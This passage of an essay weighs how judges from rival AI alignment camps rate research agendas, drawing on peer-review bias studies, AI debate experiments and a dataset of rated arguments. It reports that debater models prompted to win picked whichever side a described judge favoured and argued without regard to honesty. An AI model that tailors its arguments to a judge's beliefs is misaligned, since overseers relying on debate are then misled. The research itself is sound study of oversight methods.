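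Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right corner and capabilities research as work near the top left. This standard doesn't assume a sharp left turn, and it can separate plans that Soares grouped together. ELK would probably do well on it, because its researchers try to find out what a system knows and look for cases where each method would fail. Shah's plan would score lower where it relies on observing behaviour. Ngo admits that the exact placement of each field is subjective.

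The definition still favours some camps. Agent foundations gets the best position on the grid, while scalable oversight, which includes debate, is in the middle. The grid has no column for the usual prosaic concern of whether a theory applies to real systems. Ngo also assumes that advanced systems will have internal goals that nobody can work out from behaviour alone. He says many machine learning researchers think of AI behaviour as a bundle of rules of thumb unless someone shows otherwise. Those researchers would have less reason to rank the study of cognition so highly.

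A reviewer of Ngo's post suggested replacing "worst case" with "robust", meaning methods for situations in which people must not fail even once. Methods that people repair after each failure would count as "fragile". Much of the camps' disagreement is about whether developers will be able to learn from failures. A judge who expects plenty of chances to correct mistakes could accept this definition of robustness and still prefer to fund a fragile method that works now.

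### The premise since 2022

Both sides restated their positions in 2025. Soares had placed Hubinger's approach among those that assumed away the hard part of the problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) considered most current large language models "pretty well aligned", but he didn't think this meant that researchers had solved alignment. The same year, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that building superhuman AI with anything like current techniques would kill everyone.

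These statements are compatible, because Hubinger was describing existing models and the book is about much stronger ones. Soares predicted in 2022 that models would do better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that this would give people a false sense of security. Someone who accepted Shah's approach would also expect models to behave well, so their good behaviour does little to show whether Soares or Shah is right.

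The growth in models' abilities is more informative. AI agents now complete research tasks that would take a person several hours, and no system has yet gone through the change Soares described. This is evidence against the change coming early, but much weaker evidence against it coming later, because Soares didn't give a date or level of ability by which it should have happened.

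## How experts of rival schools rate the same work in other fields

In the MIRI and Soares cases, nobody could fully separate the effect of a judge's camp from the effect of the work's quality. Researchers in other fields have come closer by having several experts rate identical material, assigning reviewers to proposals at random, or changing only a paper's results.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

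Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then worked alone without knowing which of four language models had written each response. Each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm.

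Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses:

ICC = variance between responses ÷ (variance between responses + variance between raters + remaining variance).

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if all the raters agree on the score for each response, and about 0 if scores depend only on the rater and on chance. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors and was 0.27 for all the scores together, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses.

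This kind of ICC also falls when one rater is stricter than the other, even if they rank the responses identically. If the variance between responses is 1 and one of two raters always scores one point below the other, the ICC is only 0.67. In an AI debate, a judge who is equally strict with both sides still picks the same winner, so two judges can have a low ICC and still reach the same verdicts.

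The psychiatrists didn't differ only in strictness, though, as their average scores show.

| Factor | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.09 |
| Severity of potential harm (5 = no foreseeable harm) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.19 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.30 |

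C was by far the strictest on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm. In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different clinical philosophy. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. B asked whether the person would seek help afterwards, and failed responses that were safe but cold. C emphasised culture and circumstances, which an AI system can't see and which might make the same advice right for one person and wrong for another.

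These philosophies differed most on boundaries (how clearly a response explained the AI's limits and advised professional help where necessary). C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all the responses, so A's score barely helped predict C's.

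Scores of 4 and 2 average to 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a response that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist described the response that way, but a model trained on average scores would learn that description.

The rubric may be partly responsible for the disagreement between A and C. It defined a 2 as having no disclaimer and straying into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as stating the AI's role clearly and recommending professional care when warranted. A response that recommends seeing a doctor but has no disclaimer fits neither definition. If the rubric had scored the disclaimer and the referral separately, A and C might have agreed about what each response contained, but they would still have disagreed about whether it needed a disclaimer.

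The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics. Their scores deviated by an average of about 0.60 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for those about ADHD. The gap is modest, but it doesn't support the hope that experts will agree when the stakes are high. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive an AI should be.

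The study had only one psychiatrist per philosophy, so it can't separate the effect of a philosophy from personal habit. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so it is unclear how consistent each one was. Jafari and colleagues take C's high harm scores to mean that C found the responses more dangerous, although their rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm. This weakens their case that a single philosophy explains all of C's scores.

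The psychiatrists had no answer key, so their task is closer to judging an agenda debate than most expert reviewing is. As B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Researchers could in principle follow real users for a year and see whose scores best predicted who sought help, but they couldn't check answers to the funder's question this way.

### The same methods with different results

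Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, kept the reviewers' school the same and changed the evidence. Psychologists were arguing about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists, who used rewards to change behaviour, mostly denied this. Mahoney sent a paper to 75 guest reviewers for a behaviourist journal and received 67 reviews. The paper described an invented experiment in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles.

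Mahoney gave reviewers versions of a paper with identical introductions and methods. Some reviewers saw results that supported the behaviourist view. Others saw results that contradicted it, because he had swapped the data for the rewarded children with the data for children who only had access to the puzzles.

| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Results supported the reviewer's view | Results contradicted it |
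|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Both groups of reviewers thought the topic was relevant, but those who saw unwelcome results rated the same methods much lower. A third group saw no results and gave an average recommendation of 3.4, about the same as the reviewers who saw welcome results. This suggests that unwelcome results lowered recommendations more than welcome ones raised them.

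The paper also contained an accidental mistake. It described dividing eight children into threes, which is impossible, and its table listed twelve children. Only 25% of the reviewers given welcome results pointed this out, compared with 71% of those given unwelcome ones. Unwelcome results evidently made reviewers look harder. Finding an error is a good reason to lower the methodology score, so unequal scrutiny can bias ratings even if every reviewer honestly reports what they found.

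In an AI debate, the opposing debater could point out mistakes that a friendly judge would miss, but the judge would still decide how much each one matters.

Another of Mahoney's results suggests that reviewers don't simply side with their school. Two further groups saw ambiguous data, with a discussion that interpreted them either for or against behaviourism. Both groups tended to recommend rejection. If anything, the interpretation favouring behaviourism did slightly worse, averaging 0.5 compared with 1.4, though the difference could easily be chance. Judges in an agenda debate might similarly mark down ambiguous evidence whichever camp it appears to favour.

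Mahoney also asked the reviewers how closely they expected to agree with one another. They predicted a coefficient of 0.69 for methodology, but the actual figure was 0.03. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on judges' confidence that other experts would agree with them.

The groups were small, and 3 of 12 reviewers noticed the mistake in one and 10 of 14 in the other. Mahoney had no comparison group from the opposing school, so psychologists of any school might have found the unwelcome results less believable. Reviewers may also prefer studies that find the effect they looked for. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a paper reporting either a positive result or no difference. They gave the positive version higher scores for methods and found fewer errors in it. That preference doesn't easily explain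 Mahoney's findings, because the unwelcome version reported a clear effect in the other direction. Later experiments could show whether rewards reduce interest, and so which of Mahoney's reviewers had been too harsh.

### Close reviewers favour their field but know it better

One response to Mahoney's findings is to choose reviewers with no connection to the work. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, examined what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) would lose by doing this. At the NIH, panels of scientists score other scientists' grant applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

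Good scientists get more citations, so applicants with many close reviewers might just be better scientists. Li accounted for this by comparing applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers who were permanent panel members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones, though the two groups have similar qualifications. An applicant whose two close reviewers are both permanent therefore has more influential readers than one whose two are both temporary, but probably not a better project.

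Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Applicants for these grants had often nearly finished the research, and many published it even when the NIH turned them down. Li could therefore measure quality by counting citations to related papers that applicants published soon after the review.

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), a draft of the paper, covers almost 100,000 applications. Each additional close permanent member on a panel raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. But panels with close members were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones, and the published paper concludes that the benefits "weakly dominate" the costs. Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American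 Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

Li's draft includes a model of how a biased expert can still be useful. A committee wants to fund a project only if its expected quality is above *U*, the value of spending the money elsewhere. A reviewer from another field wants the same thing but has less accurate information. A reviewer from the project's own field has better information but gets a personal benefit *B* when that field is funded, so they recommend any project whose expected quality is above *U* − *B*.

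For example, suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, that *U* is 6, and that the close reviewer sees quality perfectly. With a *B* of 1, the reviewer recommends everything above 5. Those projects average 7.5, so the committee should follow the recommendation even though it knows about the bias. With a *B* of 3, the recommended projects average 6.5, which is still above *U*. The average falls below 6, making the recommendation worthless, only when *B* passes 4. An outsider who couldn't judge quality at all would expect every project to score 5 and would recommend none of them.

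Li's committee knows which reviewers are close and can ignore them if they are too biased. When a single judge decides an agenda debate, nobody discounts the verdict for bias unless the developer has planned for that.

### Close reviewers can also be harsher

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that experts gave lower scores to work close to their own. They ran part of a medical school's competition for research ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) diseases. They randomly assigned about 15 of the 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. This produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

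Boudreau and colleagues measured the distance between evaluators and proposals by comparing the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own publications. The most distant evaluators scored proposals about one point higher than the closest ones. Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. A ranking based only on the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150, though some of that movement is probably due to chance.

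Boudreau and colleagues think experts are harsher because they notice more problems. They found no sign that evaluators were especially hard on proposals that were both close to their own work and highly novel, as would be expected if they were protecting that work from competitors. Senior and junior evaluators also responded in much the same way to how far a proposal was from their own work. But the study didn't measure how good the projects really were, so it can't show that the harsher scores were more accurate.

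Scores also varied with novelty, which Boudreau and colleagues measured as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel proposals did badly. This evidence is weaker because nobody can assign novelty at random, and the most novel ideas may really have been worse. But if evaluators do misjudge unfamiliar ideas, an agenda that needs new concepts could score poorly even with judges who have nothing against its camp.

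The NIH reviewers in Li's study favoured work close to their own, while the medical school evaluators in Boudreau's study marked such work down. Different procedures could explain this. The NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together, whereas the medical school evaluators worked alone on anonymous proposals. People may favour colleagues they know and still be strict about ideas they know well. Removing names from a debate over agendas would reduce only the favouritism towards colleagues, because the judges would still know which agendas they were comparing.

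*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports another set of field experiments, in which 369 evaluators from seven universities could revise their scores after seeing other people's. The experiments varied how similar the other evaluators' expertise was to their own, but this had no measurable effect on their revisions. Evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing favourable ones.

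None of these grant studies measured schools of thought directly. Two scientists can cite each other and share keywords yet disagree about how to interpret every experiment. Judges A and B from the earlier example might both be experts on how models behave in tests, and a keyword measure would then place them close together.

### What excluding a camp would cost

The grant studies suggest that excluding an agenda's own camp from judging it would remove knowledge along with bias. An agent foundations researcher is more likely to know whether a new theorem solves a problem that earlier work failed to solve. A prosaic researcher is more likely to notice that a model organism's behaviour is just a side effect of its training. Each may also want their own field to get the money.

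Exclusion would probably work less well in alignment than at the NIH. A biologist with no link to an applicant may have no opinion about the applicant's theory. But if a developer excludes agent foundations researchers from judging the funder's question, most of the remaining experts will be prosaic researchers, whose agenda competes with agent foundations. They would be in a similar position to Mahoney's behaviourists reading unwelcome results. Excluding both camps would leave mainly non-experts, who can also have strong prior beliefs, as the next section shows.

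A developer also cannot yet calculate whether a camp's knowledge outweighs its bias. Li could do so because citations gave an independent, if imperfect, measure of quality. In alignment, citation counts would favour whichever camp has more researchers to cite one another. The lack of an accepted measure also prevented anyone from settling why Christiano was relatively optimistic about MIRI's work.

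The tests on finished projects that Bowkis and colleagues propose could still help if a developer used them to compare judges from the two camps. The results would show how much more accurate judges are about their own camp's work and how often they wrongly approve it. But a judge can be excellent at checking proofs and still overestimate how much the theorems matter.

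## AI debates before judges with opposing beliefs

If judges' beliefs decided their verdicts, two judges who disagreed before a debate would still disagree after reading it. Researchers have tested this with AI debates, either by asking people what they believe beforehand or by telling AI judges what to believe. To see whether having an opponent helps judges improve, they usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and no opponent replies.

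### COVID-19 claims before mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans to judge whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

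In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and were told to put winning ahead of honesty. Judges could question both debaters but had no access to the sources. Each condition had 448 sessions, and the table shows how often judges were right.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
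|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. But the groups were almost level before the debates, so the sceptics' general views had barely affected their answers. Someone who distrusts masks can still accept that cloth ones are worse than surgical ones. The experiment shows that people with unorthodox general beliefs can learn from a debate, but it is a weak test of whether debate can overcome a belief that leads people to the wrong answer.

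Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that difference arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one 60% of the time when the consultant argued for it. Sceptics in the same position switched 39% of the time, perhaps because they were warier of a confident adviser.

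The comparison is also slightly biased towards debate. The judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful.

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether a model could stand in for a particular judge. They gave GPT-4o each human judge's background and COVID-19 beliefs and had it judge the same claims. A developer who couldn't find enough agent foundations researchers might try simulating them in a similar way. In debates, the model agreed with the matching person 66% of the time, slightly less than the 68% it reached with no description of the person. Even 68% is only modest agreement, because two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of claims if their mistakes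 were unrelated.

The descriptions raised the model's accuracy on these claims from about 70% to 77%, or to 78.5% if the debaters had also read them. They did not make the model more like the person it was supposed to imitate.

### Which side a debater picks for a given judge

A debater that knows what its judge believes could argue for that. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using questions that, like the funder's, have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, and others asked for opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

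To find out what each of four AI models "believed", Carro and colleagues asked every question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently. They then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For instance, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might have to convince a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

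All four models rarely abandoned their earlier answer without a description of the judge, but did so much more often when they had one. The same happened in consultancy, where Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched even more readily than in debate. According to the earlier worked example, debaters trained with rewards for winning would say "true" to one kind of judge and "false" to the other. These models did this without such training, because they had been asked to win.

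The experiment can't show whether switching would have worked, because the actual judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had instructions to be objective and never saw the description.

Each model won more often when it defended its own earlier answer. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own leanings may explain the result better. In debates where both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, Haiku gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters and orders of presentation. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question went to the same side. Coin tosses would average about 58%.

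Carro and colleagues infer that Haiku's prior beliefs substantially affected its decisions, though they didn't measure those beliefs. If Haiku shared the debaters' moral views, as models with similar training might, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief too. It would win more often when doing so, even if it argued equally well for both sides. Alternatively, one side of many dilemmas may have better reasons, such as in the question of whether to cheat in an exam.

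In a further test, GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model without knowing which one matched the model's belief. It tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. This is evidence against the idea that the models were bad at arguing for things they didn't believe.

### People who began with a false belief

The same research group later ran a more direct test, using questions that had right answers and judges whose beliefs often favored wrong ones. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements on each. Their human experiments had 507 participants across all conditions.

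Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements that fitted the general ones. In this example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which restricted an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flight wasn't viable. Participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose between the specific statements again. Each person judged only one debate.

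About half of the judges in each condition believed the false general statement. The table shows how many judges chose the true specific statement.

| Condition | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
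| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Here the judges' general beliefs put the two groups 42 points apart at the start. Debate reduced the gap to 26 points, mostly by improving the answers of people with a false belief. More than half of those people still reached the wrong verdict. The overall gain is statistically significant, but neither group's gain is significant alone.

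The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate a little, because this group by chance started with unusually low accuracy. Another 232 people read the debates alone, and their accuracy rose by 11 points in one experiment and 4 in the other before they discussed the debates with others. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. It rose from 28% to 44% among those with a false general belief and from 65% to 70% among those with a true one.

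In the combined results, debate corrected judges whose first answer was wrong at nearly the same rate whether their general belief was false (33%) or true (38%). The false-belief group gained more mainly because more of its members had started with a wrong answer. The belief may have mattered more among judges whose first answer was right. Of these, 28% with a false general belief switched to the wrong answer, compared with 12% with a true one, though the first figure is based on only 40 people.

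Suppose a developer trained debaters with judges like these, one judge per debate. If the judges voted before reading anything, the true answer would usually win only if at least 60% of them held the true general belief. After reading a debate, about 23% would be enough. The false answer could still usually win then, but only if a much larger share of the judges held the false general belief.

Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. In the combined data from the main debate experiment and the group discussions, judges whose confidence was at least 75 were right 74% of the time.

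Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes a judge's general belief or only their answer to the question debated. They had 89 people read a debate and then answer a question about a different part of the same topic. The judges answered correctly 58% of the time, close to the result in the main experiment, but with so few judges this could be chance. The distinction matters for debates over research agendas because a judge might concede that one safety test was informative and still think that tests on current models reveal little.

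### AI judges told what to believe

The models that Carro and colleagues used as judges were mostly right before any debate. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, chose the true statement 85% of the time. To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers told a model which general belief to hold. They ran each debate once with the true belief and once with the false one. The table gives accuracy before and after debate.

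| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

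Debate moved Claude and GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief they had been assigned. GPT-5.2's shifts are too large to put down to chance. Claude's shifts in this test are small enough to be chance, but they were larger when it had to answer a question about a different part of the topic. Its accuracy on that question rose from 89% to 96% with the true belief and fell from 15% to 6% with the false one. Averaging the two belief groups hides these shifts. Claude's average accuracy on that question, for example, only went from 52% to 51%.

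Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. This would happen if Claude often deferred to the only advocate it heard, since consultants argued for the right answer half the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected some of their wrong answers, so the paper's title is too sweeping. But even after improving, Gemini was wrong in four out of five cases where it had been assigned a false belief, and its average confidence was 88 out of 100. People with a false belief were right more than twice as often after a debate, and their average confidence was about 70.

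The developer calculated the minimum share of judges who would need to be assigned the true belief for the true answer to win most debates. That share is about 47% for GPT-5.2 judges, 49% for Claude judges and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro judges, compared with 23% for people. The GPT-5.2 and Claude figures are almost the same as before the debate, so with those judges the usual winner would depend on little more than how many started with the true belief.

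### Why people and models may differ

The most obvious difference is that the people held their beliefs, while the models were instructed to adopt theirs. The researchers prompted each model to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". Later instructions required it to decide only from the assigned belief and the debate, ignoring its general knowledge, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may find these instructions contradictory. A Claude judge that kept its false belief may have been following its assigned role well, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini may differ mainly in how they resolve the conflict between the instructions.

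The instructions also made the models act as if they held their beliefs more firmly than the people did. The models' first answers matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Many participants were probably partly guessing. They could also use anything they knew, so a debater who mentioned Concorde might remind them of an aircraft they had seen on television. The models had been told not to use such knowledge.

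Carro and colleagues did try to instil beliefs without an instruction. They adjusted the internal activity of three small open models to keep it close to the pattern for a type of character, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. This method rarely produced the false belief in two of the models. It usually did in the third, Gemma, but Gemma's "well-informed" characters were also less accurate than the unmodified model. The experiment therefore can't show how a model with a sincere false belief would respond to debate.

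Another explanation is that people had more to learn. A debate could give them facts they had never heard, whereas those facts were probably in the models' training data. Models without an assigned belief had little room to improve, and only GPT-5.2 made a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 may also be too close in ability to the Claude debaters to benefit from their help. Carro and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative because they didn't vary the ability gap while keeping everything else the same.

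Some models also have weaknesses as judges that are unrelated to belief. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with no assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. In the group's 2025 experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured whichever debater spoke second. A developer can deal with order effects by showing the judge every debate in both orders, but there is no similar way to remove a judge's beliefs.

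The AI results are still relevant to agenda debates, because developers expect models to judge most debates and may well tell those models what to assume or which standards to apply. If the instructions include one camp's premise, GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that the other side's arguments could leave the model more committed to that premise. Newer models may better handle conflicts between an assigned belief and a good argument, but a developer would have to test this for each model it used.

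### How an agenda debate would differ

The COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft questions had right answers, and the debaters defending those answers could cite facts that their opponents had to explain away. One debater told the judge that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while its opponent had to argue that supersonic flight had never been reliable. In a debate between agent foundations and prosaic alignment, both sides could build a case entirely from true statements, so neither would have to defend a claim like that. The questions Carro and colleagues used in 2025 were closer to this kind of debate, but because they had no right answers, the researchers could measure only which debater won.

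The judges weren't experts either. In 2026 Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people would have weak beliefs, and average confidence before the debates was only 58 out of 100. An alignment researcher has usually heard the main arguments against their own agenda and kept working on it, so they might be harder to persuade than someone who has just learned about a topic such as mirror molecules. They would also be better at noticing when a debater misdescribes an experiment, so it isn't obvious that experts would do worse overall.

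The debaters had no practice at beating these judges. Rahman and colleagues found that letting debaters read about an AI judge did not reduce its accuracy, which is reassuring, but their debaters were ordinary GPT-4o models following a prompt. Training over thousands of debates would reward a debater for whatever wins, including any argument that a certain kind of judge reliably fails to question.

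The largest difference is that a camp has standards of evidence as well as beliefs. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed would still agree that years of scheduled passenger flights would prove otherwise, so Concorde's timetable could correct a participant in these experiments who held that belief. In the worked example, Judge B accepts that both safety experiments succeeded but thinks they reveal nothing about much stronger systems, so another success won't correct B.

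None of the three studies varied what judges counted as evidence. A more direct test would recruit researchers from both camps as judges, ask each beforehand which results would change their mind and by how much, and then show them all the same debate. If the two camps' verdicts moved closer together, the experimenters could check whether the debaters had supplied new facts or changed how the judges interpreted the existing ones.

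## Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Judges from rival camps might agree more often if they scored the debaters' individual arguments instead of deciding which agenda was right. A researcher who would fund agent foundations can still admit that a particular objection to it is good, and a prosaic alignment researcher can notice when an objection attacks a claim nobody made.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected scores of this kind to help AI models reason better about conceptual questions, which have no answer key to train on. Their main claim is that people find arguments on philosophical issues easier to judge than conclusions. They think judging an argument is easier still when it comes with its context, and sometimes when people score one quality at a time. They also claim that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions.

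For example, suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism as a moral theory. Bob could object that people's intuitions about some cases, such as the trolley problem, depend on more than consequences. Or he could object that the theory struggles when amounts of welfare are infinite. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but both supporters and critics can see that the first objection is more central and the second is harder to argue with. These judgments depend on context. If Alice had proposed the theory only for finite cases, the second objection would be almost irrelevant.

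Cooper and colleagues say that this thesis is hard to justify theoretically. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet opponents in those debates often recognise the same arguments as important.

### The data and the rubric

The 2025 version of the dataset has 951 critiques of 442 "positions", texts that make a claim or argue for one. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Sources for the positions include books, blogs and students' coursework, and AI models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people produced 1,458 ratings, usually spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short position and its critique. According to the team's release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, only a small minority of the items then concerned areas such as AI safety and decision theory, so most of the evidence comes from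 other subjects.

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing? (0 is best) |
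| Single issue | Does it keep to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. If the product is 0.25, someone who had fully believed the position should now be 75% confident in it. Raters often disagree about how much each score should contribute to the product. For instance, if a critique shows that a voting system fails some unimportant test, one rater could call this a strong attack on a minor claim, and another a weak attack on a major one. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the products.

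Some of the detailed rules could help with rival camps. Raters give no credit for appeals to authority, such as "most philosophers think dualism is false". They also score each critique as if they had never thought of it before, so an alignment researcher who has often heard an objection shouldn't mark it down for being familiar. But a critique does lose strength if it is "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position must already know the point and have allowed for it.

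### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Three people rated two critiques of this position.

| Critique | Score | Oesterheld | Cooper | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first premise already contains an "ought" | Strength | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
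| | Overall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| The second premise is really a claim about what people ought to do | Strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Overall | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first critique fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her. The second succeeds because the argument works only if the premise means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Raters can see this regardless of their views on where moral truths come from. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, missed the distinction and gave the failed critique an overall score of 0.9.

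This example is the best case for the thesis, but it is mostly a question of logic. The two camps in alignment can already agree on whether a proof is valid, but they still need to agree on arguments about what evidence means.

### The rating test

To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all of them, while Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. The raters first scored the critiques without seeing each other's scores, then discussed and revised their scores in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and further in writing. They were told to change a score only because of a point about the critique itself, never just because others disagreed.

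The researchers measured the distance between two ratings as a weighted average of the differences between scores. The overall score counts for half, the product of centrality and strength for a fifth, and the other four scores share the rest. A distance of 0 means identical ratings. The ranges in the table run from the closest rater to the furthest.

| Distance from the final average | All 52 critiques | The 23 that everyone rated |
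|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The raters' scores were fairly close at the start and moved closer by the end. In the vast majority of cases where the raters had disagreed widely, their final scores were all within 0.3 of each other. That limit is still generous, since one rater could give 0.4 and another 0.7.

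In one of these cases, raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct but largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is what the thesis predicts, but it is only one critique. Cooper and colleagues don't report how often raters with opposite conclusions judged the same argument, or how far apart their ratings usually were.

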